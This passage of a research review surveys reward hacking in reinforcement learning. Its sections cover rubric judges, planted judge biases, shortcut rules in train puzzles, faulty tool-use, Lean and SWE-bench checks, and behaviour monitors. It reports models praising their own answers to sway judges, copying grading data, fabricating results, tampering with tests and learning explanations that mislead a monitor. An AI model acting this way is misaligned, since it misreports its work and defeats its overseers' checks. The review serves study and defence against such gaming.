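The rubrics' content likely explains the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria against errors or unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against errors and unwanted content they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations don't prove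 that the imbalance caused the decline.

The 78.4% figure depends partly on how the team worded the comparison. In the prompt without the rubric, the team told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they penalise the habits that the rubric had encouraged. No human expert made the overall comparison, and each configuration had only one training run.

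A stronger judge reduced the harm. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge probably helped because it gave fewer wrong verdicts. Much of the remaining decline is probably due to what the rubric leaves out.

Rubrics are hard to repair by adding criteria for faults, because they can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it could mislead. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

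HealthBench's own rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. But they tested the same policies rather than training new ones on these rubrics, so the milder result may be due to the questions.

### Preferences planted in the judge

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced one bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer by its rubric. A second copy checked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned from the sum.

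The team trained on HealthBench and VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Planted preference | Exploited on VerInstruct | Exploited on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | never | step 68 |
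| Praise of its own answer | step 478 | step 460 |
| A set format | step 301 | never |

To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, to compare each feature's odds of appearing in answers that did well on the rubric with its odds in answers that did poorly. On each dataset, the policy exploited a feature earlier if it was more strongly associated with good answers. Such features at first spread along with good work, much as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took longest to exploit it.

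Wang and colleagues think the policy never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the set format on HealthBench because it rarely produced them there. That fits the idea of exposure, that a flaw's danger depends partly on how often the policy triggers it. The runs may also have been too short, so these two results don't show that the biases are harmless.

After the policy started exploiting the set format on VerInstruct, it was also slow to use it more widely. When Wang and colleagues explicitly asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the set format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time.

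Exploitation didn't always cancel the benefit of training. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the bias towards certain words still raised the score to 44.4, but training with the bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. All these scores come from model judges, and the supposedly clean rubric judge has biases too.

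A developer normally can't separate the bonus from the real score. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones and tests hypotheses by counting. In the six runs with exploitation, the agent's best version identified when it began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of those runs.

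### Judges that reason before they score

Letting a judge reason at length is another way to reduce wrong verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge, as a gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning learned from the gold judge. The team then trained three policies against these smaller judges.

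Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually exploited it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the gold judge's fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, even at 14 billion parameters.

Rubrics written by the gold judge didn't stop policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge from losing the gold judge's approval either. The rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning reached only 85.9, yet policies trained against it won the gold judge's approval.

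When the team read the outputs behind this apparent success for reasoning, they found that Llama-3.1-8B had learned to avoid the task and add text that led the judge to score it highly. They inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. The gold judge kept giving such outputs high scores even after the team rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy. The model also scored 89.6% in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, ranking above several much stronger models.

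The small judges may have inherited this weakness from the gold judge along with its reasoning. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, policies exploited them in the ordinary way and the gold judge's scores fell. But the outputs that fooled the gold judge also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training. The weakness therefore extends to at least one other OpenAI model.

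This also limits what a panel can detect. Mahmoud and colleagues' method finds wrongly given credit only if the panel rejects it, so it would miss an answer that fools all three members. Adding judges provides little independent evidence if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) puts several judges inside the training loop and uses their disagreement as part of the reward, which can help only where they disagree.

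### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can go out of date as the policy changes. For example, it may lack a criterion against self-praise because the original policy never praised itself. Mahmoud and colleagues describe methods that add criteria during training, such as comparing pairs of answers to find differences that the current rubric misses. They also cite a team that added criteria against long self-evaluations after seeing models write them to fool the judge.

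Revising the rubric addresses specification errors because the new criteria are based on what the policy does. But the reviser must first detect the error. If the model that compares the answers is also biased toward confident self-praise, it may add a criterion that rewards such praise. Mahmoud and colleagues leave the effect of revision on their own results to future work.

### What each domain needs

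The formula, the judge's general instructions and the training method carry over from one subject to another, but most criteria don't. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI-written summaries of medical information. Of the 41,180 criteria, 35,028 had each been written for a single conversation. When Gunjal and colleagues applied the same short list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", to every question, the policy did worse than when each question had its own rubric.

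Even within medicine, a new setting can require new criteria. *ClinConsensus* needed 30 for each of its 2,500 Chinese cases, or 75,000 in total. Unlike HealthBench, it gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of its 30 criteria, so that meeting a few easy ones can't earn a partial reward.

A developer who moves to law or engineering therefore needs new reference answers or experts, new weights and a new list of likely faults. The developer also needs to test the judge against expert marks again, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel less often in science than in medicine. For computer use or web pages, the judge must also be able to see evidence for each criterion.

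## Exact checks in logic puzzles and tool-use tasks

A program can check some criteria exactly, so the policy has no judge to persuade. These criteria can still be incomplete, as a rubric can, but such specification errors are easier to study in these tasks because they aren't mixed with a judge's mistakes.

### A rule or a list

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists facts about some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "trains with red cars go east". Since the same rule can be written in many forms, the usual checker runs the answer as a small program instead of comparing it with a reference rule. It accepts the answer if the program picks out all the eastbound trains and none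 of the westbound ones.

Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The rule "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" passes the check, but so does "train0 is eastbound", which explains nothing and can't classify a new train. Some models produced apparent rules that only listed known examples, such that a train was eastbound if it contained one of several individually named cars.

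To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, left the colours and other attributes unchanged, and ran the model's original answer on the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

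The table gives results for the hardest 250 of 1,000 puzzles. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the score each model would have received from the label check alone.

| Model | Genuine rule | Shortcut | Passes label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The label check therefore ranks GPT-5 nano first and GPT-5 third, although GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of the puzzles.

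Helff and colleagues describe the shortcuts as specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. None of the models they class as trained without such rewards took one, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with them. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. One 32-billion-parameter OLMo model took no shortcuts, while a version with longer reinforcement learning took 13. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, with none at low effort and more than 80 at high effort. But its share of genuine rules on the hardest puzzles also rose, from 8% to 44%.

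A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the label check as its reward and the other with the stricter check on renamed puzzles. They measured both scores in both runs. With the label check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment included only one run with each reward, on one type of puzzle.

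The stricter check can still accept a list of individual trains. A policy could describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes and join the descriptions with "or". This answer contains no names, so it passes when the trains are renamed, but it may fail on new trains. Both checks would accept such an answer, so the near-zero gap in the second run can't rule it out. Testing answers on trains that the policy hasn't seen would catch many of these lists.

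### Matching calls and comparing databases

Agents that work through tools, such as functions for finding and changing airline bookings, often get their reward from one of two exact checks. The first splits each function call into the function's name and its arguments, so that spacing doesn't matter, and compares them with the expected call. The second lets the agent work in a simulated service and then compares the final database with the correct one. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes τ-bench, which uses the second check, as having 165 tasks across two domains. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer and calls functions to reach an annotated goal state.

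A check that compares databases lets the agent choose how to complete the task, whereas one that matches tool calls would reject an agent that looked up a booking by name if the reference used its number. But comparing databases can also be too strict, for example if the comparison includes a free-text note that two competent agents would word differently.

Checking the final database state also misses errors outside the database. An agent that changes the booking correctly but quotes the customer the wrong fee passes. The check can't detect changes that cancel out, either. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) examined 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks that involve changing stored data, and nine of them end with no net change. An agent that did nothing would finish these nine in the correct state.

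### Audits of the checks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 attempts at tasks from four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5%. In the benchmarks with exact checks, the causes of disagreement included overly strict comparisons of the final state, a requirement for one particular sequence of calls, wrong reference answers, and searches for an exact phrase in the agent's messages. Some attempts also passed although the agent had not completed the task. Two of the four benchmarks use model judges, so 18.5% isn't the error rate of exact checks alone.

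Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark as a remedy. Instead of comparing the whole state, it checks a list of conditions, such as whether the agent added a certain calendar event. A judge scores the agent's communication only if all the conditions hold, and it can't overrule a failed one. They report that the benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' in 95.5% of cases. However, the conditions bring back the problem of side effects. If the agent also deleted a meeting, comparing the whole calendar would reveal it, but checking for the new event would not, unless somebody had added a condition about other meetings.

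Other audits found faults in the checks or their references. In *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive agents, an early version of the scoring compared strings exactly and wrongly rejected 38 of 61 inspected attempts because they cited sources in a different but equivalent format. The developers fixed this by converting answers to a common form before comparing them. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of 34 agent tasks chosen at random from a collection based on 29 benchmarks. An automated workflow flagged 14 tasks, and manual review confirmed that 12 were defective. In several of the 12, the check rejected the task's own correct reference solution.

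*SALUS* (2026) covers tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query. In BIRD, a widely used set of such tasks, a manual review found errors in 68 of 200 randomly sampled tasks (34%). The benchmark's maintainers later changed 21 of these and left the other 47 unchanged. Such errors carry over into any check that compares answers exactly with the reference.

Developers can look for such faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) fuzzes verifiers, feeding them many unusual inputs to see what they wrongly accept. One of its cases is a checker for tool calls.

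An exact check can also cover part of a task while a judge scores the rest. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to predict what a terminal, website or other tool would return after an agent's action. It combined a judge's score with a program's yes-or-no verdict on a subset of the data, at a ratio of nine to one. The model learned to raise the judge's score by praising its own prediction in the output. The team reports that its remedies worked, but they included changes to the judge's instructions and to how a program extracted the prediction, as well as the exact check, so the check's contribution is unclear.

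### Shortcuts that finished agents take

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often 13 models exploit weak checks in tasks such as preparing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The agent writes its results to files, and a grader outside its workspace recomputes the correct answer. A separate program searches the record of the run for exploits. Some agents copied answers from grading data stored near the task files. Others skipped a step and invented its results because the visible checker tested only whether the required fields were present.

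Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% on the standard tasks and from 1.2% to 22.3% on harder versions. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often, although for the models with the lowest rates the increase is too small to be significant on its own. The shortcuts in Helff and colleagues' puzzles were also concentrated in the harder puzzles.

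Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, restricting what the agent could read, and verifying each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. (The 13 standard rates average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably includes other runs.) Task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so agents could evidently complete most of these tasks without the exploits.

In Prasad, Anto and colleagues' *BAITBENCH* (2026), the shortcut is in the data rather than the grading software. An agent builds a model that predicts a number for each row of a table and tries to lower its error on a public test set. In one of the three tasks, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number depends partly on the row's features and partly on a fixed amount that differs between entities. The training data and public test set contain the same entities, so the agent can recover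 this amount by averaging an entity's known numbers. This lowers the public error but doesn't help on a hidden test set with new entities.

Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks, and model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with shared entities and 16.3% for a task with random labels, where an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn.

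The public score accurately measures error on the public test set. Averaging an entity's past values is also sensible if the finished model will only be used on the same entities. In half of the runs, the instructions forbade using the test answers but didn't mention overlapping entities, so whether those agents were cheating is debatable. In the other half, Prasad and colleagues explicitly warned against this and similar shortcuts, but the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Unclear instructions therefore explain little of the behaviour, except perhaps in GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

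Both benchmarks test finished models, and neither study trained a policy on its scores. Prasad and colleagues planted their shortcuts deliberately, while Thaman says the weaknesses in the original environment reflected common practice. Thaman also compares two DeepSeek models built on the same base. R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards, exploited 13.9% of the standard tasks, compared with 0.6% for V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers. The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows only an association. Helff and colleagues, by contrast, changed nothing but the reward.

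### Formal proof as the limiting case

Formal proof checkers are about as reliable as software gets. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement is a faithful translation of the original problem.

Lean's conventions can change a formula's meaning without any visible sign. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 because subtraction stops at zero, and 2/0 is also defined as 0. If someone translating a problem into Lean writes assumptions that contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them. If they leave out a requirement, the problem may become much easier. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, recount how the AI system Aristotle solved a weaker form of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the faulty translation until the system found a trivial proof.

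Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a program could prove there was a fault, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. The versions overlap, so the same fault can be counted several times. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398.

These faults can lower or raise a model's score. Two theorem-proving models solved none of 20 faulty problems, but after the team corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores. In training, a policy would learn nothing from an impossible statement, and it would earn reward for proofs that ignore the actual problem if a statement's assumptions contradicted each other.

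The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in earlier versions of Lean let some proofs appear accepted without the normal kernel check, which affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. These were ordinary false positives, and Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a translated theorem that passed as faithful when it was translated back into ordinary language. A later review of the proof found that the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. The developers responded with a check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, which should make a genuine proof fail. If a proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. Helff and colleagues' renaming test is similar, except that a genuine rule should still work after the names change.

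Mathematicians face the same problem when they use Lean for new results. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a geometry result whose formal proof relied on claims from earlier papers. The team had an agent based on GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove something stronger than they thought possible. Success would have suggested a fault in the formal assumptions. The agent failed, but it found wrong claims in two of the earlier papers. The team then proved the earlier claims in Lean one by one. They still checked the formal versions of their main results by hand and spot-checked those of the earlier claims.

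## Tests as the reward for coding agents

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do, so developers who train coding agents usually reward them for passing tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on chosen inputs and checks the results.

### From pull request to reward

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects, and developers build training tasks in much the same way. One of its tasks comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic missed a solution. It didn't return 0 as a fifth root of 17² modulo 17, although 0⁵ and 17² leave the same remainder when divided by 17. A developer submitted a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code, and the maintainers merged it.

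*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team turns such a pull request into a training task:

1. Split the merged change into the fix and the tests that came with it.
2. Restore the repository to its state before the fix, in a container with everything the code needs to run.
3. Add the tests and run them on the old code. They must fail.
4. Add the fix and run the tests again. They must pass. If the task fails either check, an agent repairs the testing setup.
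5. Give the policy the problem description and the old code.
6. Run the tests on the policy's patch. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

SWE-bench hides the tests from the model. It also includes regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix, to catch patches that break something else.

Steps 3 and 4 show that the tests can distinguish the old code from the reference fix. But a policy will write many other versions of the program, and the procedure doesn't show that the tests can distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

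### Wrong patches that pass

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can pass while breaking behaviour those files don't cover. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong patch to SymPy passed even though it didn't raise an error that the reference fix correctly raises.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily a model can find such patches. The study used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had screened for faults. Rajan showed a model the problem description, the tests it had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Another model then wrote a script that ran the changed code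 on six to twelve inputs and compared the results with those of the reference fix.

The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. The last column counts only differences on cases that the problem description mentions, which is a stricter measure because a correct patch can behave differently on other cases.

| Attacking model | Any difference | Difference on a described case |
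|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the study put the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 at 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi cite nearly the same figure. Rajan later lowered the rate to 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks the attacker had passed only by submitting the correct fix. When the attacker couldn't see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches over three runs matched it. When a fix is only a line or two long, solving the problem may be the easiest way to pass, although the attacker may also have remembered some of these public fixes.

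These rates show what the tests allow but don't predict what a policy will do. A policy normally can't see the hidden tests or the reference fix, and nobody asks it to cheat, but it gets many more attempts.

Ordinary attempts contain fewer clear errors. The fine-tuning set for the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B contains 5,016 trajectories whose patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case from the problem description. A model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. In two other training sets, the shares judged wrong were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts, and the percentages are shares of accepted patches, not false positive rates.

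Audits of benchmark results disagree much more. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by creating plausible wrong patches to expose gaps. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the TestJack audit rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, whereas Rajan confirmed only 0.9% as wrong.

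Much of the gap on DeepSWE may come from how the two audits define an error. TestJack rejects a patch if it fails a new test that the reference fix passes. In Rajan's sample of 1,344 passing patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference fix on a requirement in the instructions. But Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if several model reviews agreed that the difference was a real error. The audits also examined different attempts, so this explanation is tentative.

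### Correct patches that fail

The SymPy pull request fixed three problems, and the tests check all three, but the task description mentions only the missing root. An agent that follows the description exactly therefore gets no reward.

In another task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original developer's fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A correct patch without a function of that name fails with an import error.

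Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), an audit of 138 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for extra functionality. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

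OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. Choosing problems that o3 failed also favours those with overly strict tests and tends to exclude those with overly lenient tests, which let models pass.

A model can pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the release that introduced it. Training on such a task would reward the model for remembering the project's history.

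OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It retracted that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the tasks overall were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents working with a researcher then found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers found 249 (34.1%).

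Unlike the February audit, this one wasn't limited to problems that models usually failed. It found that some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. The engineers considered inadequate checking the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% according to the agents.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 passes and 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. Lenient tests or memorization could explain some of these passes.

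### Repairing the tests

Engineers repaired or retired 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks to make a second version. According to Rajan, this took 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. Without the same attack on the old version, it is unclear how much the repairs reduced this kind of error.

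Models can write new tests more cheaply, but many of those tests are wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to reject patches known to be wrong. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. One test checked for the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

A judge then read the tests and decided whether each one would block the wrong patch. Rajan checked its approvals by running the tests on both the reference fix and the wrong patch. This gave a clear answer in 61 cases, and the judge was wrong in 30. In one run, it reported that seven of eight faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

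Developers don't need the judge if they keep a test only when the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Rajan used this rule to obtain tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. A new test can still reject other correct patches, because this rule also checks it against only two versions of the program.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) try to prevent such faults when they build a task. They start from material that already defines how the program should behave, such as the specification of a version of the Lua programming language, and derive both the instructions and the hidden tests from it wherever possible. The tests mostly use the finished program from outside, for example through its command line, so the names of internal functions don't matter. Experienced engineers review every task twice. Starting from a specification works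 well for a new version of a programming language, but ordinary bug reports rarely come with one.

### Removing faulty tasks

A developer with many tasks can discard the faulty ones instead of repairing them. The Qwen team built a judge to find faulty tasks. It works inside each task's container, where it can read files and tests and run commands. It checks whether the description is clear enough to solve the task and whether the tests match the description.

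The team compared the judge with human labels. The table shows three versions, each based on the majority of three votes by Qwen-Max. All figures are percentages.

| What the judge received | Clear description: precision | Clear description: recall | Matching tests: precision | Matching tests: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 95.5 | 92.2 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| Added examples | 100.0 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
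| Added examples and the reference fix | 100.0 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 87.2 |

Deciding whether the tests match is harder, because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover. If the figures treat a good task as the positive case, as the label names suggest, then about a quarter of the tasks that the last version accepted as matching still had mismatched tests. The benchmark also seems small, since the recall figures fit a set with 47 matching tasks, in which case the reference fix helped the judge recognise 41 of them instead of 37.

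The team also compared task quality with how often a Qwen model solved each task. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it solved often, and they use computation without teaching the policy anything. A developer who keeps the least-solved tasks to make training harder will therefore also collect the faulty ones, much as Xu and colleagues did when they selected hard questions with an unreliable answer checker.

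Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. The team shows these results only as training curves for an internal model. The benchmarks' own tests have the same kinds of fault, which could account for some of the measured difference.

Other evidence on how much faulty tests harm training is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which lenient tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly rewarded code didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy evidently didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. But Arctic-SWE (October 2026) strengthened the tests in three sets of agent tasks and, according to Rajan, reported better training results.

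A few examples of reward hacking in the data used before reinforcement learning can also lead some models to hack. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, developers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two models, both Qwen, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

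### Penalising shortcuts during training

An agent can also pass sound tests without solving the problem, for example by finding the original pull request online and copying the fix. The patch is correct, but training on it teaches the policy to look for answers instead of debugging.

The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed how an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, behaved on training tasks, where 60% of its attempts passed. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent retrieved some form of the existing solution, and 72.3% of those passed. Attempts in which the agent tried to tamper with the tests or the software around them passed less often than average, as did those with patches fitted too closely to visible tests. These are only associations, and an agent may, for example, be more likely to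 tamper with tests when it is already failing a hard task.

To discourage shortcuts, the team added a *behaviour monitor* to the training loop. The monitor checks the record of each attempt, including commands, network access, edited files and the final patch, against a list of suspicious patterns. A match reduces the attempt's reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects the new records and adds any recurring shortcut to the list.

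The team evaluated the policies on three versions of SWE-bench. On average, the share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% without monitoring to 0.56% with it. The share that passed without triggering the monitor, which the team calls *clean*, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so if a policy learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, its successes would count as clean. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on the same models.

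The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A drop is expected if agents stop copying solutions, but it means the reported improvement depends entirely on counting every flagged success as a failure.

### Three ways to count a flagged attempt

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had to make the same choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

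METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the model's time horizon with them excluded and with them counted as successes.

The table shows the Qwen team's averages under the same three treatments. The team reported the percentages in the first row, and the other rows are calculated from its results for each benchmark.

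| Flagged attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Qwen without monitoring | Qwen with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 65.7% | 61.4% |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | 68.8% | 61.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varies by a factor of more than 20, although the attempts are the same. Leaving out the flagged attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even the usual method gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR states that this didn't change its conclusions.)

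The monitored Qwen policy does better than the unmonitored one only when flagged attempts count as failures. The unmonitored policy's 40.2% under that scoring may understate its ability, because an agent that looked up a solution might have been able to write one. Leaving out the flagged attempts may overstate its ability, because agents might take shortcuts mainly on tasks they can't solve.

The monitor therefore clearly reduced the behaviour on its list, but the figures don't show that it made the policy better at programming. The Qwen team also reports that the clean rate without monitoring fell sharply late in training, but this rate falls as more successful attempts trigger the monitor, even if the policy's ability hasn't changed. Running both policies with the shortcuts blocked would show more clearly whether monitoring improved that ability.

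### Can a policy learn to evade its monitor?

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran that kind of test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the grading, then measured its performance with the loophole closed. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds. The model wrote single answers rather than working as an agent.

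Without a monitor, every run on the standard set of hard problems ended in reward hacking. Most runs still ended that way when Wong and colleagues penalized answers that a model judge flagged. The resulting policies performed only slightly better than before training, and far worse than a policy trained without the loophole.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave correct verdicts except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. These worked as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. They estimate that with 10% random errors, exploiting the loophole earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The policy couldn't exploit the random errors, but it learned to write explanations that misled the real monitor.

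As the policy learned to evade the judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. Measuring the Qwen team's policies with a second monitor would therefore be better than reusing the first, but it might still miss some shortcuts.

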